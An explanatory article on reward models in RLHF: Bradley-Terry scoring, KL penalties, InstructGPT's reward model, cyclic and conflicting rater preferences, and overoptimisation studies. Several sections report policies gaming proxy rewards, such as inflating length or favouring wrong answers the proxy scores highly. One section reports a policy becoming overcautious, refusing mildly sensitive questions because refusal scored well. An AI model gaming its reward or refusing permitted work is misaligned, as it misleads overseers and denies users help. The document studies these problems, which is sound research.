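# Single-score, multi-objective and rule-based reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

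## How a single-score reward model is built and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine-learning system on a task that people can judge but cannot easily specify. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions become the system's training signal. When the system is a language model, the reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the oldest and simplest design, that score is one number for overall quality.

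In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) identifies the closest predecessor of current practice as work by Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents on Atari games from people's choices between short stretches of play. Christiano and a changing group of co-authors applied the method to language models in 2019 and then to summarising text. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, applied it to the wide mix of requests that customers type into a commercial language model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods with slight changes to the data collection. Most later reward designs, including those that keep several scores separate, change some part of this method.

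### The training loop

A pretrained language model mostly continues text. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training is all the work that turns the first kind of model into the second, and RLHF is one part of it.

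Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which labelers write good responses to thousands of prompts and the model learns to reproduce them. A copy of the fine-tuned model then becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy is the language model being trained.

A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it can give many different responses to one prompt. Labelers read several of these and pick the better one or rank them. Because they compare responses instead of scoring them, they don't need to agree on what a score like seven out of ten means. The reward model trains on these choices until it predicts them reasonably well. It can then score responses without a human reading them. The policy (the language model being trained) writes a response, the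 reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this at Anthropic roughly once a week for about five weeks.

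In RLHF, developers build the reward function from data, and it can be wrong. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the environment. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target, and the designer doesn't control how the room heats or cools. The RLHF task is also much shorter, with one prompt, one response and one score at the end. A low score on a 300-word answer therefore doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

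### From comparisons to scores

Labelers supply choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each item gets a score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

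The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Adding ten to both scores would leave the prediction at 0.73, because it depends only on the difference between them. The scores have no natural zero, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred by e, about 2.7. Bai and colleagues also convert reward scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where one point of reward score equals about 174 Elo points.

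The training data record that a labeler chose A over B, but not what score either response should get. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. The adjustment to the scores is also larger for the less probable choice, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice (0.73 if the labeler chose B, 0.27 if the labeler chose A).

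There is no settled name for this kind of model. Bai and colleagues call it a "preference model", as does *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper. They mean a model that reads one response and gives it one score. Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind described in 2022, also has a preference model, but it supplies only part of the reward, alongside a second model that detects broken rules. Elsewhere, the term means a model that reads two responses together and returns the probability that the first is preferred. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines human preference this way, as a function of a prompt and two responses, and adds the Bradley-Terry formula as a further assumption. Without that assumption, neither response needs its own score. The term remains ambiguous in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes RLHF as replacing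 hand-written rewards with "learned preference models". Three terms distinguish these meanings. A single-score reward model is the Anthropic and OpenAI kind, the preference reward model is Sparrow's component, and a pairwise preference model reads two responses together.

### Using the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy towards the highest score it can reach. Developers do not do quite that. The reward model learned from responses that resemble the starting model's, and on text far from those its scores are guesses. So the training objective includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single response y to a prompt x, the reward after the charge is

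$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy has become a hundred times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the logarithm is 4.6, and at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the penalty is only 0.09 points. Long responses can have much larger penalties because the logarithm adds up across tokens. If each of 200 tokens has become 1.2 times as likely, the logarithm is 36 and the penalty is 0.73, which is roughly the score gap that corresponds to two-to-one odds of one response being preferred over another.

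Researchers disagreed from the start about how heavily to penalize divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1, and they suspected that they could have done without it. They also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence.

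The score can also improve responses without any further training. In best-of-n selection, or reranking, the system samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues used this while collecting data, mostly with n at 16. They called it "rejection sampling", a name that Lambert uses only for a related procedure in which developers fine-tune the model on the selected responses. Best-of-n is simple, but it takes n times the computation for every reply. It also optimises the score only mildly. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of summarisation in which keeping the top k of N samples gives a divergence from the original model of log(N/k). For the best of 16, that is 2.8. A divergence of 10, which is well within the range of their reinforcement learning, would take about 22,000 samples per prompt.

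Either way, the score being optimised is a prediction of human approval, usually called the proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Overoptimisation is the stage of training or selection at which the proxy reward still rises but true quality falls. The proxy reward alone cannot distinguish real improvement from reward hacking. Telling them apart takes new human comparisons, which are slow and expensive, or a reference reward, which is a second and preferably stronger score used only as a check. Bai and colleagues made such a check by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half, and the two models' scores diverged late in training. They were cautious about the method because two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake about a bad response.

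### How OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the fullest early account of a single-score reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They then trained GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to produce the supervised starting model.

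The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts. Customers wrote four fifths of these in OpenAI's online playground, and labelers wrote the rest. Almost half the prompts were requests for text generation, and open questions and brainstorming were the next most common types. Over 96% of the data was in English. No customer contributed more than about 200 prompts, and no customer appeared in both the training and the test data.

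Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to each prompt and asked them to rank the responses. This was faster than comparing two at a time, because reading takes most of a labeler's effort and a labeler who has read all the responses can rank them together. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The whole training set therefore contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which they dropped.

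The pairs from one ranking are far from independent. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, each response could contribute to up to eight separate updates in a single pass, and the reward model overfitted before the pass ended. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a training batch. The model then scores each response once, and the algorithm computes all the pairwise penalties from those scores before making one update. This required much less computation and improved accuracy on held-out data. They used 64 prompts per batch and trained for only one pass, because further passes quickly made the model worse on the validation set.

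Their loss function is the Bradley-Terry penalty averaged over the pairs from a prompt:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeler ranked higher, y_l the one ranked lower, D the set of comparisons and θ the reward model's parameters. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses does not outweigh a prompt with four. If a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −1, the order is right and the average penalty over the six pairs is 0.26. If the model scored all four alike, the average penalty would be 0.69. The largest single contribution, 0.47, comes from B and C, whose scores are closest, so training would push hardest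 to separate that pair. The labeler may have found B and C nearly equal, but a ranking can only show that as a tie.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer changed. That layer normally produces a probability for every possible next token, and Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with one that outputs a single number. Their main text describes starting from the supervised model, but according to their appendix, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on a set of public language-processing tasks. They chose this model "mostly for historical reasons" and found similar results from either starting point.

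Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters like GPT-3 itself. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This instability was also a problem for the value function, a network that starts from the reward model's weights and estimates how much reward to expect during reinforcement learning, which reduces the noise in each update. Making both networks that large would have required far more compute for reinforcement learning.

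Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues set one by adding a constant that made the labelers' own demonstrations average 0. A positive score then means that a response scored higher than the average human-written one. Adding the constant does not change the spread of the scores.

The reinforcement-learning stage used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. The full objective has three terms:

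$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim \text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty, which is measured against the supervised model π^SFT. The third term, with its coefficient γ set to 27.8, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it after models from early runs got worse at standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. A heavier KL penalty, the simpler remedy, worked less well in their comparison because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost performance. Training used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or about eight responses per prompt, and no labeler judged any of them during training.

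Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### What post-training uses now

Everything above describes practice in 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation: instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The datasets have also grown. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts.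 Leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, and their developers no longer publish the full details.

Some newer methods drop the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (2023) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Methods that use verifiable rewards keep the reinforcement learning loop but replace the reward model's score with the result of an automatic check. The objective in *DéjàQ* (2026) has the same KL penalty as InstructGPT's, but the reward is 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known one or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes scores computed from written criteria as the extension of such rewards to tasks that no program can check.

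Learned scores are still used alongside these alternatives. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous, combines those rewards with reward models for general preferences. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component among several, used for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. How well a learned score predicts people's preferences therefore still matters.

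### How well the score predicts people

A natural benchmark for a reward model's accuracy is how often people agree with each other. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. A separate group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and held out each group in turn, training on the other four and predicting the held-out group's choices. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. The drop of under three points is good evidence that the reward model had learned preferences the labelers shared, not just the habits of particular people. However, all the labelers worked for the same company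 and followed the same instructions, so the test could not show whether the score would apply to people outside that setting.

The reward model's 72.4% accuracy almost equals the 72.6% rate at which labelers agreed with each other, but whether it could have scored much higher depends on why they disagreed. If everyone agrees on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, no model could beat 72.6%, and this one had learned nearly all there was to learn. If instead every pair has a better response, and each labeler independently misses it at the same rate, 72.6% agreement means that a single labeler is right about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match labelers about 84% of the time too. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to limit costs, so the training data cannot separate disagreement from error, and both count as noise in the loss function.

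Anthropic reported lower agreement the same year. Its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. They left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the crowdworkers' intuition, and selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing in the dialogues without checking how often they agreed with anyone else. The 63% measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, whereas OpenAI's 72.6% measures agreement among labelers who shared instructions, so the gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks.

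Bai and colleagues also tested something that matters more for training, which is whether people choose a response 73% of the time when the reward model predicts a 73% chance. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the match was very close. With harmlessness comparisons mixed in, the model was slightly under-confident. These results support using the scores as a reward, but the match holds only for responses like those in the training data. Accuracy was 74% on pairs from the original model, 70% on pairs from best-of-16 selection and 67% on pairs from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, and the data contain fewer of them. A reward model therefore becomes less accurate on the kind of responses it trains the policy to produce, which is why Bai and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons of such responses.

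### Where the criteria were merged

These percentages measure how well the score reproduces a labeler's choice. OpenAI's instructions named three qualities (helpful, truthful and harmless), which labelers had to trade off while ranking responses. For example, one answer to a medical question might be thorough but contain a false detail, while another is accurate but thin. The dataset records the answer the labeler prefers as y_w and the other as y_l, but not the reason for the preference.

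OpenAI also trained its policy on one ranking of values and evaluated it on another. While labelers were producing training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues explain, these mattered most to them. The evaluation instructions allowed an exception when one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something like medicine, law or a loan application. Prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, which Ouyang and colleagues left to future work.

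On most prompts the switch did little damage, as the 85% preference over GPT-3 shows. Few requests force a choice between helping and avoiding harm, and annotators marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. The damage appears when the two goals conflict. InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of equal size when told to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues describe compliance with harmful instructions as perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

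OpenAI's labeling interface also asked for a rating of each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and for yes/no answers about specific problems, such as whether the response failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. OpenAI dropped an earlier, broader question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Ouyang and colleagues used the yes/no answers to evaluate models. They reported, for example, that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses to tasks that should draw only on the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The loss function uses only the rankings, not these answers.

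Even if OpenAI had wanted to base rewards on the listed harms, doing so would have been difficult. Most of the harms were so rare in customers' prompts that Ouyang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between their models, and a classifier trained on such data would have seen few positive examples. Among their open questions, they mention one way to use a separate measure of harm, which is to maximise the reward model's score while limiting how often the policy behaves harmfully.

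## What a single score cannot represent and how it is gamed

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response to a prompt a single score, so it cannot represent some patterns of preference. The single score also hides differences between raters and between the instructions they follow. When developers train a policy hard against the score, training finds responses whose scores are far too high.

### Preferences that run in a circle

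Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that gives each response a single score can match the first two choices only if r_A > r_B and r_B > r_C. Then r_A > r_C, so the model gets the third choice wrong. More data or a larger network cannot help, because no three numbers can satisfy all three preferences.

A circle like this can come from people who are each perfectly consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, construct an example with three raters who rank the responses as follows:

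| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | C | A | B |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | A | B | C |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and raters 1 and 2 prefer C to A. A rater picked at random therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of each preference equal a difference between two scores, so around the circle they have to cancel:

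$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

In the three raters' data, each of these log-odds is log 2, or 0.69, so they sum to 2.08. Training can do no better than to give all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is then 0.69 per comparison, compared with 0.64 for a model that could predict 2/3 for each pair. The difference is small, but the equal scores record none of the raters' preferences among these responses.

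The example is artificial. Psychologists have long disputed whether individual people have cyclic preferences, and pooled data forms a cycle only with a particular mix of raters. For *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to build their test cases from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They derived four sets of cyclic comparisons, each using three of these criteria. Single-score reward models correctly predicted between 50% and 63% of the choices. The highest score to expect was 67%, because a strict ranking can match at most two of the three choices in each cycle.

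### Models that compare two responses

A pairwise preference model learns from the same choices with the same penalty, but it takes both responses as input together and returns only the probability that one is preferred to the other. It can therefore give 2/3 for all three pairs in the circle.

This leaves reinforcement learning without a number to maximise, because a response is now good or bad only in comparison with another. Munos and colleagues supply the comparison by training the policy against a second policy. They look for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

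$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the average probability that a response from π wins against one from π′. The solution is called a Nash equilibrium. In the circle, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more.

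In each training step, the current policy and an opponent each generate a response to the same prompt. The reward is the preference model's probability that the policy's response is better, minus one half, with the usual KL penalty. The opponent in Munos and colleagues' main algorithm blends the current policy with the starting model. They tested several blends on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The policy trained only against the starting model beat it in 94% of comparisons but won 15% against a policy trained by ordinary RLHF. The policy trained against a blend made up mostly of the current policy won 60% against the RLHF policy. Munos and colleagues do not claim that this proves their method better, because the two approaches used different learned models and they had not tuned either carefully.

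They also show that maximising the average score can select the less preferred policy even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Take three responses with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and suppose that some constraint forces the policy to give the first response twice as often as the second. A policy that gives only the first two responses, in that ratio, has an average score of 0.73, while a policy that always gives the third has an average of 0.69. Yet people would prefer the third response in 50 of 99 comparisons, because the first policy's average depends on an occasional very good response. The KL penalty is a soft constraint of this general kind, so the policy with the highest average score under it can differ from the one most likely to be preferred.

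Comparing pairs takes more computation when there are many responses to rank. For best-of-16 selection, a single-score model scores 16 responses, while a pairwise model needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 to cover each pair in both orders. Order matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a language model's judgment depends on which response comes first, even after developers shuffle the order in the training data.

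Their own design keeps the cost at one reading per response. The model turns each response into a short list of numbers, and a fixed formula compares two lists. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that A beats B are

$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Swapping the responses only changes the sign, which removes the order effect. If the second number is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the three responses sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, a probability of 70%. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. This model predicted every choice in the four artificial datasets.

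The gains on ordinary data were smaller. On RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known better answers, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a model with 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with both kinds of model and compared the policies' answers with GPT-4-turbo's. After three rounds, the policies trained with pairwise scores had the higher win rate in all four set-ups, but they also wrote longer answers, in one case 65% longer. The more expressive pairwise model may have captured more of what people want, but when the evaluation corrected for length, the policies trained with Bradley-Terry scores had the higher win rate in all four set-ups.

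Two papers from 2026 address this problem. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* represents comparisons as a weighted directed graph, which can contain cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* separates the preferences that a ranking can express from those it cannot. Both papers treat the single score's limitation as established. How much it matters in practice is less clear, and Zhang and colleagues' length-corrected results suggest that it matters little for general chat.

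### Raters who want different things

Disagreement between raters matters even when their preferences don't form a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions and learns from customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

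A Bradley-Terry model's scores depend on how often each answer is chosen, regardless of how much each choice matters. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose 1 point of benefit when the answer covers the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Covering the grant gives customers an average benefit of 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favor the answer without the grant, so that answer's score is 1.4 points higher.

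Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what the learned scores do in general. If the compared pairs are drawn evenly from all the possible responses, and there is enough data, the scores rank the responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule under which each option's total is its average chance of being preferred to the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

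Here 𝒜 is the set of possible responses, and a response compared with itself counts as one half.

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B beats C every time, which raises B's Borda count to 0.63, above A's 0.57. If the labelers had never seen C, A would have scored highest. Munos and colleagues similarly prove that whenever Bradley-Terry fails to fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the policy that wrote the responses. They expect this to affect pairwise models less, because the probability that people prefer one given response to another doesn't depend on what else was sampled.

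The same example shows why raters might lie. If the 60% who favour A pretend to rank B last, B's count falls to 0.43 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the general result, that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences, from voting theory. Paid contractors who follow written instructions have little reason to lie, but users whose feedback trains a product they rely on could have one.

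One remedy is to predict a spread of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide spread is a sign that the choices behind the score depended on information the model didn't have. The developer still has to decide whose preference should win.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Hidden context also arises when developers pool comparisons made under different instructions, as Bai and colleagues did on purpose at Anthropic in 2022. For one set of comparisons, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful and marked the more harmful response. One reward model learned from both sets to give a single score, higher for the more helpful response and lower for the more harmful one.

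A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the harmlessness test, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the helpfulness test. This is unsurprising because the two aims can conflict. The more helpful answer to a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, is also the more harmful one. A model trained on a mixture of both kinds of comparison did reasonably well on both tests. The proportions of the mixture mattered less for larger models, which were better at identifying from the prompt which standard to apply.

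The policy trained on the combined score became too cautious, and met mildly sensitive questions with refusals or advice to see a professional. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their data collection, in which crowdworkers picked the worse response to each provocation. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but saw few examples of handling such requests well. This made a flat refusal an easy way to score highly. *Constitutional AI* adds that the crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers.

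Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on the same data. They did not label which set each comparison came from, but the model still predicted a wide spread of scores where the two aims conflict. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. When the researchers marked down responses with a wide spread, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses far less often. A single-score model trained on the same comparisons does not predict a spread, so it cannot be used to detect these conflicts.

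### Measuring overoptimisation

Even a reward model that represents people's preferences well on average misjudges some responses, and optimisation selects for those mistakes. Human comparisons are too expensive for measuring this effect in detail, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the small model's score (the proxy reward) and the large model's (the reference reward, which they call "gold").

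One example from their experiments uses the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters. The average response from the starting policy scores 0 on both scales.

| Responses sampled | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
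| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the proxy gives the right answer the highest score, but with a hundred, it scores a wrong answer higher. In the last row, the reference model scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is also imperfect, which is a weakness in the experiment.

Averaged over many questions, the reference reward rises, reaches a peak and falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the reference reward with simple formulas. They measure optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, they calculate the divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, about 1 lower than the log n that Bai and colleagues used, and it reaches 10 for n = 60,000. The two curves are

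$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning the fall is slower, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000, and the prediction held.

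Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies' reference reward peaked later and higher, and the change with size was smooth enough to predict. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, and four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher reference reward and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

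The KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent this, had the same effect on the reference reward as ending training early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given divergence the reference reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

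Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mostly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may really be better across the range that labelers saw, but the reward model keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The simplest explanation, that the proxy reward is the true reward plus random noise, cannot account for the decline. Choosing the highest proxy reward would then select partly for noise. If both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed and vary equally, only half of any gain in proxy reward is real, but the true reward still rises as the proxy reward does.

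If that explanation is right, collecting new comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, raises the final reference reward by βd log k, or 1.6βd for five rounds. This supports Anthropic's practice of retraining every week, although the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the experiments did not test it.

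Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with current models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Their reference model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

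$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the divergence from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality among responses and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, more divergence brings more reward. Beyond it, the comparisons do not contain enough information to support any further gain. Developers should therefore let the policy move further when they have more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

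The limit rises slowly, by about 40% from a thousand comparisons to a million, ignoring constants. The measured peaks fitted a curve of this shape closely as M went from 600 to 300,000, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest a thousand. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts. They used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

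Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the reference reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve.

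All of these experiments leave out errors in human judgment. A synthetic reference model defines what counts as good, so the experiments measure only how far the proxy departs from that model's labels. Human labelers can choose a response that only looks right. A policy optimised against their choices can get better at looking right, and no score built from the same choices would reveal the problem.

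### Long answers and agreeable answers

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, optimised policies wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three kinds of data and measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, most of the gain disappeared. Rewarding length alone, without the reward model, reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the supervised model. They also tried several ways of discouraging long answers and concluded that the bias came mainly from the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

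Part of that gain may be real, since fuller answers are often better. But correcting for length reversed the ranking of the two methods in Zhang and colleagues' results, so evaluations that ignore length can favour the wrong method. Simple length penalties have a mixed record. In the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The study also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on length. This suggests that models learn length, an easy feature, when they lack the capacity or freedom to learn a better one.

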